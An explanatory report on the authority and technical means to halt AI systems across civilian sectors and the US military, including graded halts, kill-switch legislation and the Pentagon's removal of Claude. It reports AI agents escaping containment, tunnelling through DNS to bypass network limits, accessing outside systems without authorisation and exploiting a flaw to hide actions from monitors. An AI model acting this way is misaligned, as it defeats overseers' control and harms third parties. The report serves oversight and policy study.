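# Who could halt civilian AI across sectors, and how fast?

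## What does it take to stop an AI system that thousands of organisations use?

Hospitals, banks, power companies and government offices now do part of their work with AI models that other companies built. A few developers (the companies that train the models) supply a very large number of deployers (the organisations that use a model in their own work or products), so organisations that otherwise have little to do with one another depend on the same models. If a model malfunctions or is used to cause harm, someone may have to halt it. A halt is any ordered reduction of an AI system's activity, from slowing it down to switching it off for good. No single commander can order a halt across all civilian AI, which runs in thousands of organisations, in several companies' data centres and under many regulators. Armed forces, by contrast, have a chain of command, through which a commander can in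 principle tell every unit to stand down, that is, to stop an activity or the use of a system.

Suppose a hospital, a bank, an electricity company and a parcel carrier have all built AI agents on the same model. An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a database or a payment system. The hospital's agent orders drugs, the bank's releases outgoing payments, the electricity company's sends maintenance crews to power lines, and the carrier's assigns parcels to lorries. At all four, certain steps need a person's approval. One evening the model's developer updates it, and the agents stop waiting for approval. Nothing crashes, but drugs arrive that no pharmacist checked, suspicious payments leave the bank, and a crew sets out for a line that the control room has not yet switched off. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, a single fault that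 appears in many systems at once because they share a component.

The model that the four share is physically a file. It contains the model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word inference for running a trained model to turn an input into an output. When the bank's agent examines a payment, inference takes place in a data centre, not at the bank. The four reach the model by different routes. The hospital bought its agent from a software firm. The bank rents the model through a cloud provider, a company whose data centres run models for developers and deployers. The electricity company and the carrier send their requests straight to the developer.

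### What a halt needs, and who has it

Halting an AI system requires knowledge of what is happening and where, legal authority to order a stop, technical control to carry out the order, and a check that it worked. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what an official would have to settle before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. An official with full legal authority could still be unable to answer any of these questions.

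On the first evening of the example, no one knows everything that is happening. The pharmacist sees a strange order and suspects the hospital's own software, while the payments team suspects fraud. Only the developer knows that all four organisations received a new version at the same hour, but the developer can't see what is happening with the drugs or the lorries.

Two faults at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggest how long it can take to recognise a problem. On 9 July 2025 its engineers put a faulty code change onto machines that also served live traffic. Error rates rose, and the engineers rolled the change back within the hour, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). A fault in a model's behaviour a few months earlier lasted for days. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered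 users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Tests before release had generally looked good and trial users liked the update, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff were sure of the problem only by Sunday. That night they changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI controlled both the monitoring and the model and needed nobody's permission to act, whereas in the example the signs of trouble would be scattered across four industries.

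Legal authority lies with yet another group of people. A sector regulator is a public or delegated body with powers over one industry, such as electricity, securities or medical devices. Some can issue an emergency order, which is binding and takes effect before the usual hearing or consultation. But an order that stops the hospital's agent leaves the other three running, and a regulator of hospitals may have no power over the company that trained the model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders directly to the largest AI companies. On 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

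Technical control is the ability to make the machines stop. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has it an intervention owner, and point out that this need not be the developer. A system can be stopped at any layer from the chips to the software, and in the example different organisations control different layers: the developer can withdraw the new version, the cloud provider can stop the machines that serve the bank, and the hospital can disconnect its agent from the pharmacy's ordering system. A regulator can do none of this itself, and the House bill would not change that. Homeland Security would gain no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order, according to *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. How much a deployer can do may also depend on its contracts with suppliers, which is presumably why the trade publisher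 TechTarget advised chief information officers in August 2026 to consider AI intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts before any regulation requires them.

All this assumes that the developer has kept the model's weights to itself. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run a copy. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. It loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing. If the parcel carrier had run such a copy on its own computers, the faulty update would have reached it only if the carrier had installed it, but the developer could not then have taken the update back.

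Somebody then has to check that the stop worked. Under the House bill, the company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the government then verifies this separately through audit, operational data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The developer in the example could show that requests no longer reach the faulty version, but not which drug orders had already gone out unapproved. Only the hospital has those records, and the stop does not fully protect patients until the hospital has reviewed them.

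Time passes between these steps even when one company performs them all. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got round the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Detection was slower in another case in the same article. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

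### Grades of halt

There are less drastic ways to halt a model than switching it off. The House bill names five measures, and an official could choose among them based on how severe and urgent the danger is. The bill does not define the difference between suspending a model and shutting it down, but the natural reading is that a suspended model is meant to come back.

| Grade | What changes | Effect in the example |
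|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The model answers fewer requests, serves fewer users or gets less computing power | The agents still skip approvals, but less often |
| Remove a capability | The model keeps working without one of its functions, such as the use of outside tools | The agents can draft a payment or a drug order but cannot send it |
| Suspend | The model stops for a time | Staff at all four organisations take over by hand |
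| Shut down | The model stops, with no return in view | The four organisations need another model, or must do without |
| Fall back | Requests go to an earlier version or a backup system | The agents wait for approval again |

The idea of a graded response is older than the bill. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives developers a longer list of measures, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Besides the measures in the table, it includes restrictions on particular users and uses, and a list of approved customers who keep their access while everyone else loses it. In one of its scenarios, a company limits the number of prompts per hour for all customers except those whose work bears on safety, such as emergency services and energy firms. This exception makes sense when the danger comes from other users, but it would be a mistake in the running example,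 where the hospital is among the places where the faulty version can do most damage. The proposals cover only models that the developer, or another party upstream of the users, still controls. The paper describes such measures as largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

The higher grades of halt cause more disruption as more people come to rely on a model. O'Brien and colleagues recall two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other organisations to build much on it. Withdrawing a model that a hospital's pharmacy has used for two years would be harder, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could itself lead to deaths. They therefore want developers to prepare fallbacks for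 their customers in advance. An earlier version that still works is especially valuable because returning to it may be the only grade of halt that removes the fault and leaves the service running.

### Three triggers

The right grade depends on what has gone wrong. If the cause is a faulty update, as in the running example, the problem is in one place and restoring the old version fixes it. The hard part is noticing the fault and tracing four sets of odd events to one source.

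When a person misuses a model, it is working as its developer intended, but for a customer who means harm. A narrow halt is often enough. Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking the person's network address or access to the model, which need not affect the hospital or the bank. But in another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers find ways round a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company eventually withdraws the model from everybody, including trusted customers, because the attackers might break into the trusted accounts.

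An agent that acts outside its instructions is harder to stop, since there may be no malicious customer to block and no earlier version known to be sound. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US federal websites did things nobody had asked them to do. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found freely available information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for access to government data, though they gathered only public information. The harm seems to have been slight, but these agents were acting on computers that neither OpenAI nor its customers owned. If an agent escapes its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take several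 broader measures at once and more coordination among the parties that control them.

Loss of control is the extreme case of this third kind of trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues require the systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the running example, because the developer can still restore the old version. The House bill's broader definition would count a system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, so the electricity company's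 agent could qualify on the first evening. The choice of definition matters once an official's power to act depends on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that loss of control comes in two forms that need different halts. When the loss is accidental, for instance because many agents interact faster than people can follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. When a system works against the people trying to contain it, he recommends deliberate measures that the authorities escalate as needed and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because such a system might leave dormant copies of itself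 on other machines. He is writing about catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful for smaller incidents. An automatic cut-off suits a fault that cannot adapt, and it works without waiting for an official to act.

### The question

Somebody can stop each of the agents in the example. The hospital and the bank can disconnect their own, and the developer can restore the old version for everyone if it understands what has happened. It is much less clear that somebody could stop every system if a fault affected several developers' models or copies that no developer controls, or if a developer disagreed about the danger and refused to act. Those cases call for a halting authority, a body with the legal power to order a halt that others must obey. They also call for a cross-sector halt, which takes effect in several industries at once, whoever owns or regulates the systems. The question is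 whether one body could stop many AI systems in several sectors in time.

"In time" means before the harm the halt is meant to prevent, so the deadline differs between deployers. The parcel carrier can probably tolerate a day of misrouted lorries. The bank may have minutes, since a sent payment is hard to recover, and the electricity company has until its crew reaches the line.

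## Can a military chain of command order its AI to stand down?

If the hospital, the bank, the electricity company and the parcel carrier were units of one armed force, one person could order all four to disconnect their agents. In the United States, orders run from the President and the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, who each oversee a region or a function such as cyber operations, and then to individual units. Military law punishes anyone in uniform who disobeys a lawful order. The forces keep communications open day and night to carry such orders, and record the equipment each unit holds so that headquarters knows which units to contact.

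Stand-down orders work well for aircraft. On 29 November 2023 a US Air Force Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. Most other Ospreys kept flying for a week while investigators looked for the cause. On 6 December, when early evidence pointed to a failure in the aircraft, Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Osprey programme, grounded the whole fleet until 8 March 2024. Such an order goes to the squadrons, whose commanders stop releasing aircraft for flight, so it can take full effect within hours. The decision took longer, much as OpenAI's staff needed days to be sure that their flattering update was at fault.

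An AI model can be harder to locate than an Osprey aircraft, which has a serial number, a crew and a parking place. The model may be inside a contractor's software on a classified network, and the people using that software may not know which model it runs.

### What the rules require of military AI

An order to stop is of little use if the operator can't switch the system off. The main US rule on this is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits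 its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing, even without an order from headquarters.

The directive also repeats the AI principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

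These design rules should allow an operator to switch off the weapon in front of her, but they do not provide a way to stop every system that shares a faulty model. The directive also leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and anything else that is not a weapon system. A model that sorts intelligence reports would fall outside it, even if officers choose targets from the results. The governable principle covers the department's AI capabilities in general, but it sets no time limit for a stop and assigns nobody to order one.

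President Trump began to change these rules on 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It replaced an earlier memorandum on AI, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). He gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year, as Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains. The directive's 2023 text was still current when he signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the requirements described above may have changed since.

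The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable" and that respects the chain of command, which is close to the governable principle. Mondaq reports that it also requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of a military AI system, disable it or materially modify it. The White House's summary, as given in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026), allows such changes with prior approval.

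Such a clause protects a unit from losing a tool mid-operation because a company objects to the war. It could also slow a repair. A developer that wanted to restore an earlier version, as in the running example, would presumably have to ask first, and someone in the department would have to understand and approve the request, even at night.

An April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine may matter more in the long run. The department did not publish it, but Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. Withholding approval is enough to stop a system that needs a person to start every action, but if the AI starts the action, the person watching has to notice the problem and step in before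 the action is complete. The department told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The order to remove Claude

The best evidence on how well the chain of command can withdraw an AI model comes from a contract dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the armed forces use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, insisted on "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of the department's systems and out of its contractors' defence work. (The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a separate event.)

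Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using Claude six months to phase it out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (2026). Hegseth set the six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to a BBC article carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was designated a supply chain risk, "effective immediately", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*.

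The next day the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo went out to senior leaders on Monday, 9 March, ten days after Hegseth's announcement, and that it affected systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

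Carrying out the order took more than seven months. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to an internal memo that the trade publication Breaking Defense obtained and TechNews relayed in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). By 10 September, about a week after Davies's 180 days had run out, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to an estimate by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

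Even that announcement may not mean all use has ended. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the department was using Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that quotes the interview.

It took so long because Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified networks when the order came, so there was no approved substitute. Claude was also part of other software. Palantir's Maven Smart System supplies the forces with intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets. Its developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said in the same article that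 certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department beat that estimate, but in the meantime some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

In an emergency, US military administrators could probably have stopped the use of Claude much sooner than seven months by closing accounts and cutting connections, though they would have had to accept gaps in the work. Nobody claimed that Claude was malfunctioning, and the long phase-out presumably let the work continue while the department found replacements. Resistance by the supplier doesn't explain the delay, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with a smooth transition.

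### What an order cannot reach

The first difficulty is that a commander can only stop the systems she knows about. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's first inventory of its AI left out classified projects and that the department had no complete plan for finishing the inventory. The removal of Claude suggests that the records were still incomplete in 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products, which it probably would not have done if it had a full list.

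Accounts of the removal also conflict. Michael said on 10 September that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources, who include former officials and contractors, said Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to report progress, and the sources were mostly anonymous. But if a senior official and people close to the work can disagree about whether a model is still running, a stand-down would be hard to verify.

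Headquarters should know more about autonomous weapons than about office software, because Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before its development and again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so units ordered to stop using them might disagree about whether the order covered their own. Hegseth's order was more specific because it named a supplier. He has since announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It could put more of these weapons under one commander, depending on which systems it takes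 over.

Contractors, unlike service members, have no military duty to obey. The department's power over them comes from contracts and procurement law, and they can go to court, as Anthropic did twice. A federal judge in California ruled in its favour on 27 August, but the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a second designation, made under another statute, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government was still opposing the request on 18 November.

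Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision before the department had completed the legally required review. Hegseth could tell a unit to stop using Claude without that review. The delay and litigation arise when the department also wants to bind companies.

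The appeals court also had to consider who controls a model after it is installed on government systems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. If Anthropic cannot reach the installed copies, stopping them is up to the department and the contractors who run its networks.

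Some units may be out of contact when the order goes out. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A weapon that can fight without a radio link may not receive an order to stop. Only the limits its engineers and commander set beforehand would still apply, which is why the directive's rule on time and area matters.

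Allies are outside the US chain of command. Some use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, according to the BBC. Hegseth can direct Palantir's work for his own department, but he can only ask another country's forces to stop using a model.

Finally, commanders may not want to stop. Military Times found that some military users were slow to give up Claude, and that others prepared to go back to it because they expected the dispute to end. One official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this", so the duty to obey had some effect even on people who thought the order wasteful. The pressure to keep a useful tool is much greater in a war. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with AI's help. A commander who lost that help mid-campaign could reasonably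 argue that stopping endangered troops.

Davies's memo allowed for this argument. Units could apply for an exemption if an activity was critical to a mission, directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. They also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve exemptions. Having one person decide is simpler than having four regulators each decide their own exemptions, but every exemption leaves part of the system running. That may be acceptable in a contract dispute. But if the model were working against its operators, the exempted copies could be the most dangerous, because they would be serving the most critical missions.

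Unified authority gives the military an advantage over civilian government. In the running example, a commander could order all four organisations to disconnect their agents on the first evening, without asking which regulator had power over each one. She would still need the developer to trace the strange drug orders and payments to one update, and administrators or contractors to disconnect the agents. Civilian officials need the same help but can't demand it with a single order.

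## Who can switch off the running copies of a civilian AI system?

Outside the armed forces, who can stop a model depends largely on how each organisation got it. In the running example, the developer can cut off the electricity company and the parcel carrier directly, because their agents send every request to the developer's machines. It has less control over the bank, which rents the model through a cloud provider, and over the hospital, whose agent came from a software firm. Organisations can also license the weights for private use, download an open-weight model, or use a small model that runs on a phone or laptop.

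| Route | Who can stop it | What the developer can see | What keeps running after the developer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer; the deployer, for its own agents | Requests and answers, but not their effects | Actions already sent; any backup model the deployer has set up |
| Resale through a cloud provider | The cloud provider; the deployer; the developer, if its contract allows | Depends on the contract | The provider's copies, until the provider withdraws them |
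| Weights licensed for private use | The licence holder | Little or nothing | The licensed copy, until the holder switches it off |
| Inside another vendor's software | The vendor; the deployer, by turning the feature off; whoever supplies the vendor with the model | The vendor's traffic, often without the names of its customers | The rest of the software, and the agent too if the vendor changes models |
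| Open-weight model | Whoever runs each copy, or the company hosting it | Nothing, unless the developer hosts the copy | Every downloaded copy |
| Model on a device | The device's owner; the maker, through a software update | Little, unless the device reports back | Devices that are offline or have not installed the update |

Each customer of a developer's own service has a key, a long password that its software sends with every request. Once the developer cancels the key, new requests fail. The developer can also monitor the traffic, as far as its privacy terms allow. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company monitors its most capable ("frontier") models in most internal and external deployments. A developer with similar monitoring could see the electricity company's agent write a dispatch order, but not whether the power line was live.

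A cloud provider runs its own copies of the model, and the deployer's contract is usually with the provider. The developer may therefore have to ask the provider to withdraw a faulty version. The part cloud resellers played in the June 2026 withdrawal illustrates this. When a customer licenses the weights and runs its own copy, the developer can end the licence and stop sending updates, but the customer still has to switch off the copy. If the copy runs on a network with no internet connection, the developer may never know whether the customer has switched it off.

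The hospital's route is the most complicated. The developer deals with the software firm as one customer, though the firm's requests may come from hundreds of hospitals. Cutting off the firm would stop the agents at all of them, and the developer can't single out one hospital unless the firm labels its traffic by hospital. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide on a shutdown in such cases. Either could act alone, the firm by disabling the agent for everyone and the hospital by disconnecting its own. It would be better to settle who decides in the contract than during an incident.

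Backup models complicate a halt further. A vendor or deployer can set up an agent to switch to a second model when the first stops responding, so that work continues through an ordinary outage. After a halt, the agent might therefore carry on with another developer's model. Switching would help in the running example if the second model waited for approval, but not if an attacker had planted harmful instructions in the agent's files, because the second model might follow them too.

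Models on devices are the hardest to count. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI is on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says. On-device models are usually much smaller than hosted ones, so they may matter less in an emergency involving the most capable systems. But a faulty one could still do damage if a manufacturer had built it into millions of products.

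### Precise and blunt ways to stop a model

Emergency shutdown comes from industries such as oil refining, where safety systems halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues applied the idea to AI at several levels, from chips and data centres through software to network connections. Each level has at least one party that can intervene, using narrow or broad measures. The owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A network operator can block one address or cut the links between many addresses. At the software level, a company can restrict a customer's access to the model or block a particular harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task.

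Broad measures cause more collateral disruption but require less knowledge. The developer in the example has to know which version is faulty before it can withdraw that version alone. Someone who knows only that several agents are misbehaving might have to stop the whole model, including for many users whose agents are working properly. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a large incident may justify this. They also advise policymakers to ask whether a measure is politically as well as technically feasible, which matters when hospitals are among the customers who would lose service. Cutting off a data centre's power or network is an even broader measure and has its own difficulties.

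A measure aimed at a single chip or network address can also be imprecise. Large models run across many chips, and data centres commonly move requests between groups of machines, so disconnecting the chip that handled a suspicious payment might only send the agent's next request elsewhere. Blocking one network address could cut off many employees or customers who share it. The most precise controls are probably those closest to the agent's own identity, such as its account, its key or its permission to use a certain tool.

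The levels don't correspond neatly to companies or, as Feldgoise and colleagues warn, to the usual layers of AI technology. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models, so it could intervene at several levels without asking anyone if a Gemini model were running on its own cloud. A smaller developer that rents its machines would need its cloud provider's help to disconnect them, but could withdraw the model by itself.

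### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

A developer can choose to halt part of its own AI work, as OpenAI has shown. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), but work on products for customers continued.

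The September pause was broader. It followed the 20 September training run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agent found that it could still use the domain name system (DNS), which normally translates website names into numerical addresses. It disguised its questions as DNS requests and sent them to the chatbot through a public service. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

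This probably did not take tool-using agents away from customers, including any hospital or bank that used those models, although read literally it would have. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that when OpenAI announced that the pause had ended on 1 October, after 11 days, it spoke of resuming training and "internal inference". In November OpenAI again described it as a pause of internal training. So the episode shows that a large developer can suspend a whole class of activity on its own research machines and restart it when satisfied with the repairs. It is weaker evidence about customers' agents. The technical controls may be similar, but pausing a service would interrupt other organisations' work, whereas a research pause mostly delays the developer.

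An automatic shutdown should have ended OpenAI's training run when the monitoring system raised its alert, but it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Business Standard reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. That confusion may explain why a person took two and a half hours to stop it by hand, since staff may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong when an automatic shutdown doesn't trigger.

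OpenAI used the pause to test its defences with teams of agents. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, so switching off the machine where an agent started might not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them.

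On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI reported patching the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI could stop its own machines, but doing so would not undo what the agents had already done on other people's machines.

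### Why stopping an agent does not cancel its instructions

The same problem arises for every deployer. When the bank's agent pays an invoice, the harness sends the model the details, the model replies with a payment request, and the harness passes the request to the bank's payment system. That system checks that the agent has permission and puts the payment in a queue. If the developer withdraws the model a minute later, the agent can't decide what to do next, but the payment system will still process the queued payment. Similarly, the hospital's supplier will still deliver the drugs, and the maintenance crew will keep driving.

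Someone therefore has to cancel these actions separately, through the payment system, the supplier or the control room. A sudden stop can also leave work half done. If the bank's agent had frozen a customer's account while it checked a payment, the account might stay frozen until an employee noticed. This is a reason to prepare a shutdown procedure that records unfinished tasks, though there may be no time to use it on a dangerous agent.

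The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on these problems on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the advice that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including by cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model's infrastructure. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* gives a shorter version from the agency, which is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug".

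Cutting the connection to the model is not always enough, because an agent may hold credentials that work without the model. It may have a key to another company's service, or a login session that stays open. If the agent has scheduled a program to run every hour, that program can keep using the key after the model has stopped. The NCSC tells organisations to include these keys and sessions in an agent's "blast radius", the area it can damage. It recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. Administrators can then revoke one agent's access without locking out employees. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests in IT Brew that companies do this with controls they already have, such as those in AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on AI models.

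The NCSC's guidance distinguishes between systems in which people approve actions beforehand, systems in which people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In the running example, the faulty update removed the approval step without anyone at the four organisations deciding to. The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. If the hospital's ordering system had itself rejected any order without a pharmacist's approval, the update would have caused delays and complaints, but no unchecked drugs would have arrived.

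An agent can also cause trouble on a system whose owner has never heard of the agent's deployer. The owner can block the agent but can't switch it off, and may not know whom to contact. The NCSC therefore asks organisations to make their agents' activity as easy as possible to trace back to them. In earlier guidance, from May 2026, it told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

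Many organisations have not yet put this advice into practice. In a survey that the software company Kiteworks published in July 2026, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in the finding, and some of those organisations may have controls they haven't tested. But an untested control is a poor basis for an emergency plan, as OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown shows.

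### A few suppliers and a long tail

Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He is right if the aim is to stop every model everywhere. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey leans towards larger companies, but even if the true share were much lower, there would be far too many deployers for an official to contact one by one.

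A handful of companies could probably stop most use of the strongest hosted models if they agreed to, or if someone could compel them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop many of these models, and a small number of cloud companies run them for customers. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 29%, 20% and 13% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Those figures cover all kinds of computing, so they are only a rough guide to who runs AI.

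Open-weight models limit what such a halt would achieve. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap changes with each release, and a model that matches another on tests may be less reliable in use. But if the gap stays that short, withdrawing a hosted model because of a dangerous ability would keep that ability from determined users only for months.

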